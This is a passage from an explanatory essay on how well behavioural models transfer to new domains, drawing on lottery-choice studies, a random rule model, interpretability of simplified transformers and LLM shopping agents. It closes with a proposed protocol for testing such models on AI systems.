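The interval relies on exchangeability, which here means that the new domain comes from the same population as the old ones and is no more likely than they are to be unusual. Adding one domain to the n old ones creates (n + 1)n possible pairs, and the researcher has already observed a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of them. Even if every pair that involves the new domain is worse than all the others, a randomly drawn pair still falls below the 95th percentile of the observed errors with probability at least 0.95 × (n − 1)/(n + 1). Allowing for the lower end as well, the interval contains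 the new error with probability at least

2 × 0.95 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) − 1.

With 44 domains, this comes to 81%.

### Forty-four groups of people

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to human data from 14 papers, treating each of 44 groups of subjects as a domain. The subjects had stated their certainty equivalent for each lottery, the sure amount they considered as good as the lottery. The researchers compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible algorithms: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries.

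Within a domain, both flexible algorithms had a lower held-out error than the two economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, although the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The economic models were more reliable between domains. The 81% interval for the normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both intervals start at the same point, so the random forest does just as well when transfer is easy, but the economic models avoid the worst failures.

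### When theory has the advantage

Andrews and colleagues found evidence that learning the quirks of one group does not fully explain why flexible algorithms transfer poorly to others. Thirty of their groups came from a single study across 30 countries, in which 29 groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of them. Among these 30 groups, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across all the methods, although the people came from different countries.

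The economic models' advantage appeared when the lotteries changed. The paper illustrates this with a made-up case. One group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility fits this exactly if the utility of x dollars is x^0.576, and a trivial decision tree fits it by answering "$3" to everything. A second group values the same lottery at $4, and both models miss by $1. A third group faces a new lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3, less than the lottery's worst prize. (The paper gives a different exponent, which doesn't reproduce the $3, but its prediction for the new lottery is almost the same.)

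Statisticians call a change in the questions "covariate shift" and a change in how people answer the same questions "model shift". A theory helps with covariate shift because it specifies how answers to different questions are related. It has no special advantage under model shift, because the new group answers the same questions differently from the group whose answers were used to fit the model.

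To check this explanation, Andrews and colleagues used only the lotteries, not the answers, to predict the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's. Knowing the lotteries used for fitting cut the squared error of these predictions from 2.57 to about 1.0, while knowing only those used for testing barely reduced it.

Whether the larger prize varied in the fitting data was the best predictor of how the random forest's error compared with prospect theory's. In three domains, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. For models fitted in one of these domains, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for models fitted in other domains.

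These three domains account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. The upper end of the interval, 6.42, is the 95th percentile, so these pairs could make up much of the tail above it (an inference that is not in the paper). A forest fitted to data with only two prizes can't be expected to predict much about others. The ratio of 1.4 elsewhere is therefore a better guide to how much theory helps when the original data are reasonably varied. The gap also narrowed when the researchers fitted the models on three domains instead of one.

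### Twelve rules for choosing a lottery

A newer study, also with human data, complicates the contrast between theory and flexible algorithms. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) fitted several models to people's choices in 9,831 of the roughly 13,000 pairs of lotteries in the choices13k data set. He then tested the models, without refitting them, on data from CPC18, a 2018 choice prediction competition with different people and different lotteries. The part he used covers 686 people and 180 pairs.

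His own model contains 12 rules, such as "choose the lottery with the higher minimum" and "choose the one with the higher maximum". Each rule recommends the left lottery or the right one, or abstains. Two of the 12 rules represent inattention: one always picks left and the other always picks right. The predicted chance of choosing left is the weight on the rules that recommend left, divided by the total weight on all rules that don't abstain.

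In a choice between a certain $30 on the left and an even chance of $80 or nothing on the right, the model predicts left 55% of the time if the minimum rule has a weight of 0.3, the maximum rule 0.2 and the two inattention rules 0.25 each. If the left lottery could also pay nothing, the minimum rule would tie and drop out, and the prediction would fall to 0.25/0.7, or 36%.

The rules have no parameters to fit, but their weights come from a softmax formula with 143 free parameters. The formula takes in 12 features of the pair, such as the difference in average payout. The model is simple because a person can read each rule, not because it has few parameters.

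The errors below are mean squared differences between predicted and observed choice rates. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the second error by the first.

| Model | Held-out error, choices13k | Error, CPC18 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 | 8.3 |
| Rule model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 | 1.3 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 | 1.3 |
| Value-based network | 0.0192 | 0.0323 | 1.7 |
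| Neural prospect theory | 0.0206 | 0.0325 | 1.6 |
| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 0.0318 | 1.4 |

On CPC18, the typical error was about 12 percentage points for the rule model, 13 for the context-dependent network, and 18 for the three models ranked below them. The context-dependent network is the most flexible of the neural benchmarks because it maps both lotteries directly to a choice probability. The three models below it must value each lottery separately before comparing the two, and the last two also keep the formula of an economic theory. The models with this extra structure did worse on both the original and the new data, so a structure that economists find natural can be the wrong one for these choices.

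The rule model and the context-dependent network lost nearly the same proportion of their accuracy between choices13k and CPC18, so the rule model already had most of its CPC18 lead on choices13k.

The mixture of theories is a neural model that switches between several utility and probability-weighting functions depending on the lotteries on offer. The review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes a machine-learned mixture of this kind as a new theory of risky choice that is likely to drive future studies. However, the mixture's performance fell sharply on CPC18. Seror also scored the models on individual choices using the Brier score, a measure of squared error. The mixture scored 0.271, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering "50%" every time.

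Seror concludes that much of the mixture's advantage was specific to one data set. In support of this, he found that the mixture could fit randomly shuffled choice rates quite well, while the rule model could not fit them at all. But overfitting usually makes a model mediocre on new data, not worse than guessing, so it would be worth ruling out a technical mismatch in how the new lotteries were entered into the model.

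The rule model's predictions carried over fairly well, but its account of which rules people use is uncertain. A specification test rejected its formula for the weights of nine of the 11 rules tested. A second way of estimating the weights gave the always-left rule 11% instead of 28%, and a rule based on the most striking difference between prizes 23% instead of 9%. The published transfer comparison also leaves out boosted decision trees, a flexible algorithm without readable rules, which had an even lower error of 0.0096 on choices13k.

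Seror's test also uses only one pair of data sets and tests transfer in only one direction. By Andrews and colleagues' reasoning, one pair is too few to give any useful guarantee about how the model would perform on a third data set.

### Noise that belongs to the data set

The way researchers collect choices can bias every model they fit to those choices. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared several models and data sets and found such a bias in choices13k. It affected pairs where one lottery stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. Nobody who prefers more money has a reason to take the dominated lottery, but people's choices in these pairs were consistently closer to 50/50 in choices13k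 than in other data.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the choices in this online data set were simply noisier, and a model with structured decision noise supported this. In Seror's model, the two inattention rules carry 54% of the weight, which is consistent with noisy choices. He attributes this partly to the online setting but warns that the two rules may also absorb other kinds of prediction error. At the average weights, the model would give the right-hand lottery a 26% chance of being chosen even if all ten other rules favoured the left.

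A model can transfer poorly between groups that have the same preferences if their choices are not equally noisy. Suppose two groups value every lottery identically, but one has an inverse temperature of 2 and the other of 1. Where the first group picks the better lottery 90% of the time, the second picks it 75% of the time. A model fitted to the first group and tested on the second would be off by 15 percentage points on those choices, although it has everyone's preferences right. A flexible model could do worse by treating the noise as a preference, for example by learning that people don't mind dominated lotteries.

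An LLM's choices are noisy, and the sampling temperature, a token limit or a strict answer format can change how consistently it answers. Two studies of the same LLM may therefore disagree for reasons that have little to do with its preferences.

### Simplified copies of neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of a network also replace it with something simpler, and they face the same problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested for it in small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023). They simplified part of a trained network and counted how often the simplified version made the same prediction as the original, which is the fidelity measure used for decision trees.

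The first task was bracket matching. The networks learned from 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to predict which closing bracket came next when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. One test set used arrangements from training with different bracket types. Others used new arrangements or deeper nesting. The original networks were almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% correct on deeper nesting.

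A transformer finds the matching bracket using attention, which compares a list of numbers at each position with lists at earlier positions and draws information from the best matches. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists from 32 dimensions to the few along which they varied most in 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions left, the simplified network agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket arrangements, but on new ones it often failed where the original succeeded.

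Another simplification, which needed no data, made the network put all its attention on the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. The simplified version was faithful to the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

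In the second task, larger networks with four layers learned to predict the next character in Java functions. The researchers also tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention component at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest for a component that helps copy names used earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no gap for Java functions with deeper nesting.

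These failures probably occur because the reduction keeps the features that vary most in the training data. It may drop a feature that varies little there but is essential for new cases. In the bracket task, the simplified network, with eight dimensions, reproduced many of the original's mistakes at familiar depths but failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Behavioural models can have the same fault. If the search dropped part of a rock-paper-scissors program because it barely improved prediction against the 15 bots, that part might still matter a great deal against a sixteenth.

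These networks were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. Later researchers have also questioned whether findings carry over from one network to another. In their position paper, *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most studies of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, examine a single network, often at a single point in its training. They cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found the high-level mechanisms to be consistent across training stages and network sizes. But they also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features, can find different features when researchers train them from different random starting points.

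### Do fitted parameters carry over?

A model's form might suit two tasks even if its parameters have to change between them. Psychologists have often treated a learning rate or an inverse temperature as a trait that a person brings to every task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) dispute this for reinforcement-learning models of people in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. If they are right, a learning rate fitted to one task partly describes that task.

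Zhang and colleagues fitted the same three choice parameters to LLMs in a stable and a changing bandit task, which allows a rough check of whether the parameters are traits of the models. The results given earlier cover DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash at two reasoning settings each, or six cases. If the parameters were traits, the six cases should rank in a similar order in both tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0 for the inverse temperature, 0.2 for curiosity and 0.1 for habit (calculated here, not in the paper).

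The habit parameter may be more stable than that figure suggests. Excluding o3-mini at its higher reasoning setting, the five remaining cases rank in the same order in both tasks. But six cases are very few, and dropping an exception after seeing the results makes almost any pattern look better. The two tasks also have different reward scales, which affects the size of the parameters but shouldn't affect their order.

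A change of prompt can be just as disruptive. Suppose a product with a 10% share in the mock shop becomes 10% cheaper. The choice model predicts that the share rises to 11.6% using GPT-4.1's price coefficient from the original prompt, and to 22.7% using the coefficient from the prompt about a price-sensitive user. A seller who kept the old coefficient after the prompt changed would underestimate the gain in share by a factor of eight. GPT-4.1 did what the prompt asked, and the error arises because the choice model had no term for the user's instructions.

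### The same 80 choices, two predictions

The shopping agent that picked the better-rated product in 80 of 100 pairs can show why simplicity sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Suppose the ratings in every pair differed by 0.2 stars. One researcher fits a logit, in which the log-odds of picking the better-rated product grow in proportion to the difference in ratings. The 80% rate gives log-odds of 1.39 at 0.2 stars, so the fitted slope is 6.93 per star. Another researcher fits a decision tree that uses only which product has the better rating. Both models fit the 100 choices equally well.

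Now the shop offers pairs that differ by a full star:

| How the agent really chooses | True share | Logit | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the difference in ratings | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% |
| By which rating is higher, with a fixed rate of error | 80% | 99.9% | 80% |

The logit's assumption about proportions lets it predict a case unlike any in the data it was fitted to. This is very useful if the agent chooses in the way the logit assumes, but it leads to confident, wrong predictions if the agent doesn't. The original choices can't show whether the assumption holds, because the difference in ratings was the same in all of them.

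Simple models have a second advantage, even on the kinds of cases they were fitted to, because their estimates are less noisy when data are scarce. With 100 choices, the standard error of one overall choice rate of 80% is 4 percentage points. If a flexible model sorts the same choices into ten groups of ten, the standard error for each group is nearly 13 points, and the model will fit some of that random variation as if it were a pattern. This advantage shrinks as the data grow, which is one reason a simple model is more attractive in a study of 30 people than in one of 90,000 LLM choices.

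More data does not correct a model that has the wrong form, and the usual checks may not reveal the error. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, simulated learners whose behaviour they knew and fitted them with standard reinforcement-learning models that left something out. The incomplete models could pass a range of goodness-of-fit tests and still give biased estimates of the parameters they did include. The problem is worst when nobody knows what is missing, because then no alternative model includes it.

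A biased parameter may be harmless in the original environment because it makes up for something the model leaves out, but the two errors no longer cancel when conditions change. The logit model of shopping agents failed in this way when the products became nearly identical, greatly underestimating the effect of a 1% discount.

### A transfer test for an AI system

Andrews and colleagues had to work with whatever experiments other researchers had run, so the people and the lotteries often changed together. With an AI system, a researcher can give the same agent every set of questions, and every agent the same questions. A test of a behavioural model could take advantage of this in five steps:

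1. Define the population of environments in which the model is supposed to work, and draw from it at random. For a shopping agent, each environment might combine a product category, a price range, a page layout and a prompt.
2. Keep the version of the AI system and its sampling settings fixed, and ask each question several times to measure how much the answers vary.
3. Fit the simple model in one environment, freeze all its parameters, including the inverse temperature, and predict the choices in every other environment. Repeat this with each environment as the starting point.
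4. Do the same with a flexible model, such as a random forest, and with a rule that needs no fitting, such as "buy the cheapest" or "every option is equally likely".
5. Refit each model in each environment to find the lowest achievable error and the deterioration.

The number of environments matters more for the guarantee than the number of choices in each. If the researcher uses the largest error observed across n environments as an upper limit, then by the formula above a new error stays below it with probability at least (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 80% with nine environments, 90% with 19 and 95% with 39. Collecting more choices from the first shop would not change these figures.

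If a simple model transfers well and the flexible one fails, the simple model has probably captured something general about how the agent chooses. If the flexible model transfers better, the simple one most likely has the wrong form. When both fail, refitting only the inverse temperature can help show why. If that removes most of the error, the agent's priorities stayed the same and only its consistency changed. If it doesn't, the new environment probably changed the priorities, as the price-sensitive prompt did, or introduced a factor that neither model includes.

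It also helps to separate changes in the products from changes in the prompt. New products with the old prompt test whether the model can extrapolate, and a good theory should beat a random forest at this. A new prompt with the old products tests whether the agent's behaviour is stable, and a theory about products won't help with that.

The guarantee applies to an environment drawn at random, so it does not cover the worst case. A page that a seller designs to exploit the agent after studying it is not a random draw, and the error there could be far above the limit. A new release of the LLM is not a random draw either. Andrews and colleagues calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens when the new domain comes from a different population. If some kinds of domain can be up to three times as likely as before, or as little as a third as likely, the one-sided guarantee for 44 domains falls from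 91% to 77%, and the researcher also has to reweight the observed errors. Nobody knows whether a factor of three is enough to cover an update like the one that moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row to the top. It would be safer to rerun a sample of the environments on each new release before relying on the old parameters.
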